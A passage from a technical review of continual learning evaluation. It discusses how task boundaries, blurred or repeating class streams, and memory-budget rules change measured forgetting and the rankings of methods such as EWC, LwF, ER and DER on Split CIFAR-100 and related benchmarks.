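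Filat and colleagues divided 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech university internet provider into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so at every length, each task starts two days later in the week than the previous one. A small transformer network used two days of measurements to predict the average connection duration in the next ten minutes for 100 busy addresses. The network and the training procedure were the same for all three task lengths.

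Their scores are squared errors multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. Forgetting and backward transfer follow the usual formulas, with errors in place of accuracies and the signs adjusted so that positive forgetting still means results on old tasks got worse, and positive backward transfer means they improved.

| Method | Average error (9 / 30 / 44 days) | Forgetting (9 / 30 / 44 days) | Backward transfer (9 / 30 / 44 days) |
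|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 | 0.36 / 0.10 / −5.65 |
| ER | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 | 1.67 / 0.45 / −1.95 |
| EWC | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 | 0.60 / 0.11 / 0.75 |
| LwF | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 | 0.89 / 0.21 / 0.62 |

With 30-day tasks, forgetting is almost zero for every method, so a researcher might conclude that this stream needs no protection against forgetting. With 44-day tasks, fine-tuning forgets substantially, while EWC and LwF improve slightly on old tasks. EWC has the highest average error with 9-day tasks but the lowest with 44-day tasks.

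Several details weaken the comparison. The researchers divided the target by its maximum in each task's training data, so moving a boundary can change the scale of the errors. Each task also had its own test data. Training stopped when validation error stopped improving, so the number of training steps could differ between splits. The paper reports no repeat runs, which makes the small differences at 9 and 30 days hard to interpret. The jump at 44 days is much larger, but it comes from one dataset and one starting point.

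Filat and colleagues also propose a way to identify fragile splits before training. They move each boundary by up to a day and measure how much the differences between tasks change. The 9-day split was the most sensitive and the 44-day split the least, yet the 44-day split produced the most unusual forecasting results. The measure tests small shifts in boundaries, while the forecasting comparison tests large changes in task length, so the two findings are compatible. But they didn't train models on the shifted boundaries, so they haven't shown that the measure predicts unstable forgetting scores.

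### When the learner never sees the boundaries

Korte and colleagues distinguish between task boundaries that change the training and those that change only how researchers group the test results afterwards. If training never uses the boundaries, the final network and its loss and accuracy on each example are the same wherever the boundaries fall. Measured forgetting can still change, because it is calculated task by task.

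Dividing the same ten classes into tasks differently changes the average forgetting of the random guesser described by Michel and colleagues, even though its final accuracy is always 10%. Its average forgetting was 16 points with five tasks of two classes. It would be 10 points with two tasks of five classes and 21 points with ten tasks of one class.

When RanDumb learns without pretraining, it converts each image into a fixed set of random features and updates running averages for the classes, one image at a time. The final averages don't depend on how the classes are grouped into tasks, so Prabhu and colleagues compare the same CIFAR-100 score, 28.6%, with other methods' results on several splits. In results they collected from earlier papers, ER with 1,000 stored images scored 15.7% with ten classes per task and 8.3% with two.

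Most continual learning methods do use the boundaries, in different ways:

- EWC calculates which weights are important when a task ends.
- LwF saves a copy of the old network at the same point.
- A multi-headed network uses the task to select an output layer.
- A class-incremental network may use the split to set its available outputs.
- Replay may use it to decide which images enter or leave the memory.

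Korte and colleagues consider replay the strongest case, because the split then affects which data the network trains on. By contrast, they say that boundaries are only annotations for a single-headed network trained online with ordinary gradient descent. The last two items on the list depend on the implementation. A network with all 100 outputs active from the start needs no boundary to set them, and a memory that accepts or rejects images one at a time doesn't need one either. (Methods that work without announced boundaries raise further questions about how to detect a change.)

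The way classes are split into tasks affects even plain fine-tuning on the usual Split CIFAR-100 benchmark, because the network makes many passes over each task's images in shuffled order. Merging two tasks of five classes into one task of ten puts all ten classes in every pass, so the network learns to distinguish pairs of classes it would otherwise never have trained on together. The argument that the split should not change accuracy therefore applies only when the sequence of training examples stays the same, as in a single pass in a fixed order.

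The forecasting experiment doesn't meet this condition either. Fine-tuning does nothing special at task boundaries, but its average error almost tripled between the 30-day and 44-day splits. The boundaries could still influence training through the repeated passes, early stopping and rescaling within each task. Korte and colleagues cite the experiment to support their argument, but it can't distinguish a change in the network from a change in how its errors were grouped.

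The researchers' own experiment uses artificial data. A small "teacher" network turns ten input numbers into two outputs, and its weights move gradually along a fixed path. A larger "student" network learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs at 5, 10 or 50 points on that path, where each point is one task. The 10,000 training examples are split evenly among the tasks, giving 2,000, 1,000 or 200 per task, and the student makes ten passes over each task. The researchers ran this with five different starting networks and measured the student's error on every task at the end.

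Finer division changed which parts of the path the student retained. The student's final error was higher on tasks unlike the last one and lower on tasks similar to it, even when those similar tasks had come much earlier. The paper doesn't report how far each task's error rose from its earlier best. The finer split also changes the data, because the student learns from 50 versions of the teacher instead of 5. The experiment shows that granularity can matter, but it doesn't test the prediction that a learner unaware of the boundaries would be unaffected.

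Both experiments are closer to domain-incremental learning, because the forecaster always predicts the same quantity and the student always has the same two outputs, rather than a growing number of classes to choose from. Their results are therefore not a good guide to how much forgetting would change on Split CIFAR-100. The effect there could well be larger, because a new split also changes which classes the network compares during training and how many it must choose from at each test. The CIFAR-100 comparisons show large effects on accuracy, but they change the size of the first task, the number of tasks and the weights in the score at the same time.

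Forgetting may depend on which classes are grouped into a task, as well as how many. Korte and colleagues cite a study of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. The study found about 9.8 points more forgetting when tasks grouped facts by type of relation than when they grouped facts at random. A comparable test on CIFAR-100 would keep ten classes per task and compare groups of similar classes with random groups. To measure the effect of the boundaries alone, researchers could train one network on a fixed sequence of images, save it at regular intervals, and recalculate forgetting with the task boundaries in different places.

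## What if boundaries are hidden or blurred, or old classes return?

In the usual Split MNIST experiment, a network makes many passes over images of 0 and 1, switches abruptly to 2 and 3, and never trains on a 0 again. The training procedure is also told when the switch happens. Researchers can change each of these conditions separately by leaving the switch unannounced, overlapping the pairs in time, showing each image only once, or bringing the zeros back later. The problem stays class-incremental under van de Ven and colleagues' 2022 definition, because the network still has to identify the digit.

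Published benchmarks often change several conditions together. *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (Koh, Kim et al., 2021) introduced one called i-Blurry. *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (Moon, Park et al., 2023) proposed a more random version, Si-Blurry. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini et al., 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which old classes returned but the boundaries stayed sharp.

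| Experiment | Does the learner know the boundaries? | Are they sharp? | Passes over the data | Do classes return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Split CIFAR-100 | Usually | Yes | Many | No |
| Online Split CIFAR-100 | Varies | Yes | One | No |
| i-Blurry | No | Only for some classes | One | Some do |
| Si-Blurry | No | Only for some classes | One | Some do |
| 2023 competition | Yes | Yes | 20 by default | Yes |

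### When nobody announces the boundary

At each task boundary, EWC estimates the importance of each weight and LwF saves a copy of the network. If no signal triggers these steps, EWC has no penalty to apply and LwF has no outputs from the old network to reproduce, so both methods reduce to fine-tuning. HAT also needs a signal to start a new mask. Moon and colleagues point out that existing prompt-based methods use task boundaries in training too.

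Saving a copy of the network shortly after a task switch may not help much, because the network could already be damaged. De Lange and colleagues found that accuracy on old tasks can collapse within the first few training steps of a new one. Saving copies at fixed intervals removes the need for a signal that the task has changed, but some copies will still be saved when accuracy on old tasks is low. *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning with Anytime Inference* describes the difficulty as deciding when to preserve old knowledge and which knowledge to preserve, and proposes transferring it on a schedule.

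Experience replay needs no boundary if its memory can be updated one image at a time. Reservoir sampling is a standard way to do this. Once a memory of $m$ images is full, the $n$-th image in the stream enters with probability $m/n$ and replaces a stored image chosen at random. Every image seen so far then has the same chance of being in memory. If the memory holds 500 images, the 1,000th image has a 50% chance of entering and the 50,000th has a 1% chance.

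Some recent methods attach what they learn to classes instead of tasks. *Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning* (2025) learns prompts for each class and labels each image by the nearest class average. Every training image comes with a class label, so the method needs no other signal. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) questions whether the network needs to choose between prompts.

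The labels in a batch can reveal the task even when a sharp boundary between tasks is hidden, as Zeno and colleagues noted. Inferring the task is much harder when the tasks overlap.

### When each image arrives only once

The word "online" doesn't specify whether the learner knows the task boundaries. *Inclusive Training Separation and Implicit Knowledge Interaction for Balanced Online Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) uses it to mean only that the learner makes a single pass over the data, while in *CLIP model is an Efficient Online Lifelong Learner* (2024) the learner also doesn't know when the task changes.

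A single pass rules out some ways of choosing which images to store, including iCaRL's, which needs all the images of a class at once. The *Supplementary Materials for Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (2023) exclude this procedure and two others for the same reason. Moon and colleagues instead used reservoir sampling and drew half of each training batch from the stream and half from memory. EWC in its usual form also breaks a strict one-pass rule, because it revisits a task's images after training to estimate which weights matter. To follow the rule, it would need to keep a running estimate during training.

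A single pass over the data can also make forgetting look milder because the network learns less, as in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits. Comparing forgetting between online and multi-pass experiments therefore also requires learning accuracy, which is the accuracy on each task right after training on it.

Choosing a learning rate is also difficult, because a learner that sees the stream only once can't go back and try a different one. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) addresses this by testing each method at three learning rates, the largest 100 times the smallest, on both clear boundaries and Si-Blurry. It reports the average as well as the separate results.

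### How researchers build blurred streams

i-Blurry has two settings, $N$ and $M$. To build a stream, a researcher:

1. Chooses $N$% of the classes at random as disjoint classes and treats the rest as blurry classes.
2. Divides both groups evenly among the tasks. A blurry class is a "head" class in the task it is assigned to.
3. Puts all the images of each disjoint class in its own task.
4. Puts most images of each blurry class in the task where it is a head class, and a small number, set by $M$, in every other task.
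5. Presents the images once, without telling the learner when the task changes.

*Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) uses ten tasks with $N=50$ and $M=10$. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so each blurry class contributes 500 − 9 × 10 = 410 images to the task where it is a head class and 10 to each of the other nine tasks. Each task contains 2,500 images from five disjoint classes, 2,050 from five head classes and 450 from the other 45 blurry classes.

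Every task in this stream includes 55 of the 100 classes. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of classes, 3,825 appear together in at least one task, compared with 450 in ten disjoint tasks of ten classes. The learner can therefore compare many classes that the usual split keeps in separate tasks, although often with only ten images of one class. Setting $N$ to 100 gives the usual disjoint tasks. Setting it to 0 puts every class in every task, so no new classes arrive after the first task.

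Moon and colleagues objected that i-Blurry gives every task the same number of new classes and the same mix of disjoint and blurry ones. They compared it with a year of search data from Naver, a South Korean search engine, in which interest in different topics rises and falls irregularly. Si-Blurry makes the division random:

1. A disjoint class ratio determines how many classes are disjoint, and the researcher picks them at random.
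2. The researcher assigns each class to a random task, so tasks can have different numbers of classes.
3. A blurry sample ratio determines what share of the blurry classes' images to take out and scatter at random across the tasks.
4. Each task combines its disjoint classes with its blurry images.

Moon and colleagues set the disjoint class ratio to 50% and the blurry sample ratio to 10%. On CIFAR-100, this scatters 2,500 of the 25,000 blurry images, or about 50 per blurry class. The i-Blurry stream described above places 90 images of each blurry class outside its main task. The 10 is a percentage in Moon and colleagues' setup and a count of images in the earlier one, so two papers that both report "M = 10" may have used different amounts of overlap.

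*Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Si-Blurry as a one-pass form of generalized class-incremental learning. In that broader setting, tasks can have different numbers of classes, classes can return, and a task can contain more images of one class than another. *GACL* (2024) tests several combinations of the two Si-Blurry ratios, which shows a method's reliability better than a single setting would.

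*CBA* (2023) uses another construction, Blurry-K, in which K% of one task's training data can appear in other tasks, so no group of classes stays disjoint. Calling a stream "blurry" therefore doesn't fully describe it either.

### How blurring changes accuracy and rankings

*New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2021) varies how much classes overlap in the data stream while keeping the dataset fixed. It measures overlap by the average number of different classes in each incoming batch. A value of 1 means the ten CIFAR-10 classes arrive one after another. DER++ is a replay method that also stores the network's earlier outputs, and ER-ACE and ER-AML are the paper's own replay methods. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

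| Average number of classes per batch | ER | DER++ | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 36.2 | 40.4 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 31.1 | 37.3 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 44.5 | 47.9 |

Each method gains 11 to 14 points from the lowest overlap to the highest. ER's gain is slightly larger than the gain from switching to ER-ACE when classes arrive one at a time. DER++ is worse than ER at the lowest overlap but leads it by 5 to 6 points at the next three levels. A paper that tested only one level could rank either method higher, depending on the level it chose.

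Moon and colleagues tested whether the randomness of Si-Blurry makes it harder than i-Blurry, using CIFAR-100 and a pretrained network. CLIB, a replay method from Koh and colleagues, reached a final accuracy of 72.12% on i-Blurry and 72.09% on Si-Blurry. MVP-R, Moon and colleagues' own method with 2,000 stored images, scored 84.44% and 84.42%. DualPrompt, which learns prompts and stores no images, fell from 64.90% to 56.82%, and its five runs on Si-Blurry ranged from 53.68% to 61.68%. Of these three methods, only DualPrompt, the one without stored images, did noticeably worse on Si-Blurry, although Moon and colleagues describe it as the more difficult benchmark.

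Another experiment varied the share of disjoint classes in Si-Blurry and measured both final accuracy, tested at the end of training, and anytime accuracy, the average of tests throughout training, each on the classes seen so far. MVP here is the version without stored images.

| Share of disjoint classes | DualPrompt, final | MVP, final | DualPrompt, anytime | MVP, anytime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
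| 0% | 72.31% | 73.83% | 68.85% | 67.86% |
| 50% | 56.82% | 62.59% | 67.07% | 68.10% |
| 100% | 48.68% | 53.40% | 71.45% | 73.35% |

Making all the classes disjoint lowers final accuracy by more than 20 points for both methods but raises anytime accuracy. Anytime accuracy probably rises because early tests cover only a few classes when the tasks are disjoint, but almost all of them when the tasks overlap. Disjoint tasks can therefore look harder or easier depending on the score used. With no disjoint classes, final accuracy also has standard deviations of 8 to 9 points.

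Few of these comparisons measure forgetting directly, but *CBA* reports it for Split CIFAR-10 with 10% blurring. With 200 stored images, ER had 44.15% accuracy and 40.33 points of forgetting. Adding the paper's module, which adjusts the classifier during training, raised accuracy to 48.42% and reduced forgetting to 30.60 points. For DER++, increasing the memory from 200 to 500 images raised accuracy from 49.25% to 51.81%, but forgetting also rose, from 31.50 to 33.28 points.

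The usual forgetting formula is also harder to interpret on a blurred stream. If half the classes appear in every task, a task's accuracy can rise or fall because the network has trained further on those classes, not because it retained or lost anything. Measuring forgetting by class would avoid counting the same class under several tasks, but accuracy on a class that keeps returning could still recover through new training.

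### When old classes return

A class can return even when the boundaries between tasks are clear. For example, the digit 0 might appear only in the first and fourth tasks. Methods that give each task its own outputs or sub-network must then combine several scores for the same class, and methods that store a class's average feature must update it. LwF needs no change to its loss, because the network can match its old outputs for a class while also training on new examples of it.

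*Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) introduces two generators for streams in which old classes return. The slot-based generator takes the number of tasks $N$ and the number of classes per task $K$. It splits each class's images into equal portions and assigns them to tasks at random, with at most one portion of a class per task. Each image appears in exactly one task.

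When MNIST is divided into five tasks with $K$ digits each, $K=2$ gives the usual Split MNIST and $K=10$ puts every digit in every task. With $K=4$, the five tasks have 20 places for ten digits, so each digit appears in two tasks, with half its images in each. Up to 30 of the 45 pairs of digits can then share a task, compared with five in Split MNIST.

Hemati and colleagues used this generator on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. ER's advantage shrank as repetition increased, though other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. On Tiny-ImageNet, LwF eventually overtook ER. EWC did best with a very weak penalty, while strong penalties reduced its accuracy to about the level of fine-tuning. These experiments don't isolate the effect of repetition, because raising $K$ also puts more classes in each task.

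The sampling-based generator can produce streams of any length:

1. For each class, it draws the task of first appearance from a chosen probability distribution.
2. For each later task, it decides at random whether the class returns, using that class's repetition probability.
3. It divides a fixed number of images equally among the classes present in each task and draws them from the dataset, so individual images can repeat too.

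Hemati and colleagues generated a stream of 500 tasks in which every class had a 20% chance of returning in each later task. Early on, a class's accuracy dropped to zero as soon as it was missing from a task. Later, missing classes kept much more of their accuracy, even under fine-tuning. The gap between ER and fine-tuning narrowed from about 25 points after 100 tasks to 7 after 500. Both networks had trained five times as long by then, so the change reflects longer training as well as repetition.

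Results are less encouraging when classes repeat unevenly. In another CIFAR-100 experiment, 90% of the classes appeared in every task after their first, while the other 10% had only a 10% chance of returning each time. The researchers measured final accuracy over all classes and, separately, over missing classes (those seen earlier but absent from the final task).

| Method | All classes | Missing classes |
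|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 58.0% | 5.0% |
| ER, reservoir sampling | 57.7% | 11.4% |
| ER, equal memory for each class | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| ER, more memory for rarer classes | 60.8% | 52.2% |

Accuracy on missing classes varies by 47 points but overall accuracy by only 3, so overall accuracy alone understates the effect of replay. Reservoir sampling does badly because it copies the stream's class imbalance into memory. Frequency-aware replay (last row) sets each class's share of memory in inverse proportion to the number of tasks the class has appeared in, so a class seen in two tasks gets ten times the quota of one seen in twenty.

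The 2023 competition tested repetition on a wider range of methods. Each stream had 50 tasks of 2,000 CIFAR-100 images, and entrants were not allowed to store raw images. The organisers later tested three of the finalists' methods on a stream without repetition, with 20 tasks of five classes each. The table gives final accuracy, and the scores with repetition are averages over three streams.

| Method | With repetition | Without repetition |
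|---|---|---|
| HAT-CIR, the winner | 62.75% | 24.30% |
| Horde | 41.11% | 3.39% |
| DWGRNet | 40.91% | 7.59% |
| ER, 2,000 stored images | 21.91% | 25.35% |
| LwF | 9.83% | 1.82% |
| EWC | 7.14% | 1.71% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.83% | 1.67% |
| Joint training | 65.12% | 65.12% |

With repetition, all three finalists' methods beat ER by at least 19 points, and the winner came within 3 points of joint training. Without repetition, ER beat all three, though it led the winner by only about 1 point.

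All three methods combine several networks or feature extractors. The final version of HAT-CIR trains new networks on each task and scores a class using the networks that have seen it. The competition report suggests that repetition helps because each class appears alongside different classes at different times. Without repetition, only one task's networks have seen any given class, and their scores must be comparable with those of networks trained only on other classes.

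The two tests also differed in size, since the streams with repetition contained 100,000 training images, counting repeats, against 50,000 without. The teams had also designed their methods for repetition. The baselines were weak. Without repetition, fine-tuning scored 1.67%, while a network that learned only the last five classes perfectly would score 5%. The reversal between ER and the finalists is convincing for Horde and DWGRNet, but its size depends on these details.

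Researchers are still developing methods for these streams, such as the one in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025).

### Is the strict setting the right test?

Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2022), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, argue that a ban on returning classes artificially worsens forgetting. A robot that handles objects or a self-driving car will keep meeting things it has seen before. They think the focus on forgetting has made replay seem more necessary than it is and has drawn attention away from other goals, such as using old knowledge to learn faster. They also suggest that there may be little point in still recognising something that never occurs again.

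Their main evidence comes from earlier experiments by Stojanov and colleagues, in which a network learned objects from different 3D views. Even a little repetition improved accuracy, and with more repetition, accuracy approached that of joint training. A later study found the same when networks learned to reconstruct objects without labels. In the long streams that Hemati and colleagues tested in 2023, even fine-tuned networks accumulated knowledge, which also supports the argument.

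*Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) argues that allowing classes to return is not enough. One of its examples is a robot that pushes boxes with hidden contents. The right way to push depends on the box's centre of mass, which can vary continuously, so the problem has no natural tasks or classes. Using a method like LwF would require choosing how strongly to preserve the robot's old behaviour. Too little protection would cause forgetting, but too much would stop the robot from correcting behaviour that was never very good.

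Another example is facial expressions, described by 12 muscle movements that are each on or off. Treating every combination as a class would give 4,096 classes, and 32 movements would give over 4 billion, far more than the images in any likely dataset. This is a problem for iCaRL, which stores examples that represent each class's average. These examples show that popular methods rely on a manageable set of classes. Mitchell and colleagues don't test the methods on these problems, so they don't estimate how much accuracy would suffer.

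The case for the strict setting is that it controls what the learner can relearn. If zeros return in the fourth task, good final accuracy on zeros may come from the new images rather than from anything the network retained. The strict setting rules this out because old classes never return. Disjoint tasks are also easy to build from existing datasets. Both groups of critics accept part of this case. Cossu and colleagues expect the strict setting to remain useful, and Mitchell and colleagues say researchers choose it for its reproducibility, transparency and simplicity. Van de Ven, who did much to define the three scenarios, co-wrote both the Mitchell paper and the competition report.

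The experiments with repetition also support keeping a strict test. Horde's fall from 41.11% to 3.39% shows how much it depends on seeing classes again, which its competition score would not show. In the uneven streams, fine-tuning scored 58.0% overall but only 5.0% on missing classes. If a rare class matters, such as an unusual hazard on the road, the strict setting may be closer to the real problem than a stream where every class returns often. Cossu and colleagues' point about things that never recur doesn't apply to a class that recurs rarely.

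Disjoint tasks cause errors besides forgetting, however, because they prevent the learner from comparing classes across tasks. Khademi Nori and Kim call these errors task confusion. Returning classes reduce both forgetting and task confusion, so the resulting improvement doesn't measure how much forgetting the strict setting caused.

The strict setting is a reasonable test of what a learner can do when old classes never return, but its rankings are a poor guide to streams where they do. The sampling-based generator can be used to test both cases. Each class appears in only one task when the repetition probability is zero, and in every task after its first when the probability is one. Running the same methods at several values in between, with total training fixed, would show how much repetition each method needs.

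## How does access to old data change the result?

A learner that has kept some images of old classes can train on them again, even when those classes never return in the data stream. In 2026 experiments on Split CIFAR-100, experience replay ended with an accuracy of 10.5% when it kept one image per class and 55.0% when it kept 50. Two papers that test the same method under different memory rules can therefore report very different results.

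### What a learner may keep

Class-incremental studies use six main rules, some of them in combination:

| Rule | What the learner keeps | What happens as classes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| No stored data | The network, and sometimes summary statistics | Little or no growth |
| Fixed total | Up to $M$ old images | Each class gets fewer images |
| Fixed number per class | $R$ images of every class | Memory grows with the number of classes |
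| Generated examples | A generative model that imitates old images | Memory depends on the size of that model |
| Stored features | Compact descriptions of old images | Each example takes less space than an image |
| Model copies | Old networks, or parts of them | Memory grows if every task adds a copy |

*FETCH* (2024) follows the stored-features rule. It passes each image through a fixed encoder, then compresses and stores the resulting features. After each task, it decompresses the stored features and retrains only the final classifier on them. Because the encoder never changes, old features still match new ones.

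Zhou and colleagues consider storing a fixed number of images per class unsuitable for real systems because the memory keeps growing, so they use a fixed total in their experiments. For benchmarks with 100 classes, common choices are 2,000 images in total or 20 per class. These give the same memory size only once all 100 classes have been introduced.

### 2,000 images in total, or 20 per class

With a fixed total of $M$ images and $n$ classes seen so far, each class gets $\lfloor M/n \rfloor$ images, where the brackets mean rounding down. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks of ten classes, the two rules give:

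| After task | Images per class, fixed total | Images stored, fixed total | Images stored, 20 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 3 | 66 | 1,980 | 600 |
| 5 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 22 | 1,980 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The two memories reach the same size only after the tenth task, when training is over. During the second task, a learner with a fixed total can replay ten times as many images as one with the per-class rule. Over the nine tasks in which replay is possible, it has an average of almost 2,000 old images available, compared with 1,000 under the per-class rule. A large first task narrows the difference. If the first task has 50 classes, the learner starts the second with 2,000 images under the fixed total and 1,000 under the per-class rule.

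A fixed total memory size should help average incremental accuracy more than final accuracy, because the memories are nearly the same size by the last task.

How often the network trains on stored images depends on the sampling procedure as well as the number stored. Zhou and colleagues add the stored images to the new task's training set. During the second task, which has 5,000 new images, 200 stored images would make up 4% of that set and 2,000 would make up 29%. Hsu and colleagues instead take half of every batch from memory. Then each of 200 stored images would appear 25 times for every pass over the new data, and each of 2,000 would appear 2.5 times.

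### Images or weight penalties in the same space

EWC uses memory to store the old weights and importance estimates for its penalty, though it stores no images. Hsu and colleagues calculated how many images would fit in the same amount of memory and compared the two uses on Split MNIST.

They used online EWC, which maintains one running set of importance estimates instead of a separate set for each task. Their network had two hidden layers of 400 units and took images of 32 × 32 pixels. Leaving out small terms, online EWC's extra storage comes to

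$$(1024\times 400+400\times 400)\times 2=1{,}139{,}200$$

numbers. An image has 1,024 pixels, so about 1,100 images fit in the same space if each pixel takes 32 bits, like a weight. With 8 bits per pixel, about 4,400 images fit. The researchers chose the images at random and divided the memory equally among the tasks seen so far. The table gives final average accuracy in the class-incremental version, over ten runs.

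| Method | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.71% |
| Online EWC | 19.77% |
| Equal penalty on changes to all weights | 22.52% |
| Replay, about 1,100 images | 90.78% |
| Replay, generated images | 91.24% |
| Replay, about 4,400 compressed images | 95.59% |
| Joint training | 97.53% |

Online EWC's extra memory produced no measurable improvement, but using the same amount of memory to store images brought the network within 2 points of joint training. Online EWC reached 98.04%, though, when it was given the task identity.

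The comparison understates how many images the space could hold, because the researchers had padded the original 28 × 28 images with blank pixels. Without the padding, about 5,800 would fit. The "compressed" version also loses no information, since MNIST pixels are already 8-bit numbers. But digits are unusually small and simple. The space taken up by the same number of weights would hold far fewer large photographs, and each photograph would cover less of the variety in its class.

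Generated images did about as well as 1,100 real ones on MNIST, but they do much worse than real images on harder data. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) collected results from single-pass experiments on CIFAR-10. Generative replay used 34.5 MB and scored 15.3%, about the same as fine-tuning. Experience replay with 1,000 real images used 3.07 MB and scored 41.3%. These generators are older, so the result is weak evidence of what current image generators could do, but current ones would take up much more space.

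### How accuracy grows with the buffer

In *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026) tested a wide range of buffer sizes on Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks of ten classes. They compared ordinary ER with ER-ACE, which computes the loss on new images separately so that these images interfere less with the outputs for old classes. They also compared random selection of the stored images with their own selection method, MERS. The table gives final average accuracy in percent over five runs, all with the same class order.

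| Stored images | Per class | ER, random | ER, MERS | ER-ACE, random | ER-ACE, MERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10.50 | 12.79 | 20.79 | 29.89 |
| 300 | 3 | 14.67 | 19.52 | 31.76 | 39.60 |
| 500 | 5 | 19.86 | 25.74 | 35.80 | 43.71 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 28.48 | 35.40 | 42.27 | 50.00 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40.45 | 45.58 | 49.41 | 54.80 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 51.23 | 54.81 | 55.32 | 59.03 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 55.03 | 57.06 | 57.96 | 60.07 |

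Accuracy is still rising when the buffer reaches 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set. Doubling the buffer from 1,000 to 2,000 images adds 12 points of accuracy for experience replay (ER) with random selection and 7 for ER-ACE.

The differences between methods shrink as the buffer grows. With random selection, ER-ACE leads ER by 17 points at 300 images but by only 3 at 5,000. MERS improves ER-ACE by 9 points at 100 images and by 2 at 5,000. In the middle of the range, selecting images with MERS helps about as much as doubling the memory, since ER-ACE scores slightly higher with MERS at 500 images than with random selection at 1,000.

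The most common alternative to random selection is herding, which iCaRL uses. For each class, it first computes the average feature vector $\mu$ of all the training images. It then picks images one at a time so that the average of the chosen ones stays as close as possible to $\mu$:

$$p_k=\arg\min_{x}\left\|\mu-\frac{1}{k}\Big[\phi(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\phi(p_j)\Big]\right\|$$

where $\phi(x)$ are the features of image $x$ and $p_1,\dots,p_{k-1}$ are the images already chosen.

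MERS tries to represent the variety within a class as well as its centre. In the simpler of its two versions, a stored image "covers" every image of its class whose features lie within a set distance. For a set $L$ of stored images, the method maximises

$$F(L)=\sum_{m}\alpha_m\Big|\bigcup_{x\in L}B^{(m)}(x)\Big|$$

where $B^{(m)}(x)$ is the set of images that $x$ covers in feature space $m$, and $\alpha_m$ is the weight of that space. One feature space comes from the classifier. The other comes from a network trained without labels on the current task's images, which may preserve details that don't matter for the current classes but will help to distinguish them from later ones. The table shows results for the version that replaces the fixed distance with a gradual measure of similarity. Both versions need the extra network during training but discard it after each task, so it takes up no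 permanent memory.

Herding's advantage over random selection depends on the replay method. In the same study's main experiments, which used a different class order, herding scored 29.80% with ER and 1,000 images, while random selection scored 26.04%. With ER-ACE, herding scored 42.71% and random selection scored 43.30%. Masana and colleagues found that herding beats random selection on long sequences of tasks but not on short ones.

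Yanowsky and Weinshall also report less forgetting when they select images using features learned without labels. But more memory doesn't always reduce measured forgetting, as Chaudhry and colleagues found for EWC with stored images.

### Counting stored networks as memory

Limiting every method to 2,000 images doesn't equalise their memory if some also keep old networks. DER, for instance, keeps all its earlier feature extractors. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) calls this extra memory the "model buffer" and proposes converting its size into an equivalent number of images. Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to a wider set of methods.

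The 32-layer network they use on CIFAR-100 has 463,504 weights of four bytes each, and a CIFAR image takes 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 bytes. One network therefore takes up as much space as

$$\frac{463{,}504\times 4}{3{,}072}\approx 603$$

images. After ten tasks, DER has nine more feature extractors than a method with a single network. To match its memory, the other method should be allowed about 7,430 images instead of 2,000. With twenty tasks, the number is about 13,470.

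The table gives final accuracy in percent under both rules. WA rescales the output weights to correct the bias towards new classes. MEMO resembles DER but shares the earlier layers between tasks and adds new copies of only the later ones.

| Method | Ten tasks, 2,000 images | Ten tasks, equal memory | Twenty tasks, 2,000 images | Twenty tasks, equal memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 41.01 | 55.61 | 38.69 | 61.09 |
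| iCaRL | 49.52 | 58.52 | 45.12 | 61.88 |
| WA | 52.30 | 59.26 | 48.46 | 63.18 |
| DER | 58.59 | 60.26 | 53.95 | 57.85 |
| MEMO | 58.49 | 61.98 | 54.23 | 62.97 |

Most of DER's apparent advantage on CIFAR-100 came from having more memory. When the methods have equal memory, its lead over iCaRL with ten tasks shrinks from 9 points to less than 2. With twenty tasks, it goes from 15 points ahead of plain replay to 3 points behind.

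DER's scores also differ between the two rules, by 1.7 and 3.9 points, although the networks and the 2,000 images were the same both times, so differences of that size between methods are not reliable. The loss of a 15-point lead is convincing, but the finding that DER is worse than plain replay is less so.

The equal-memory test also makes the problem easier, because the 13,470 stored images are 27% of the training set. With that much old data, five quite different methods finish within about 5 points of one another.

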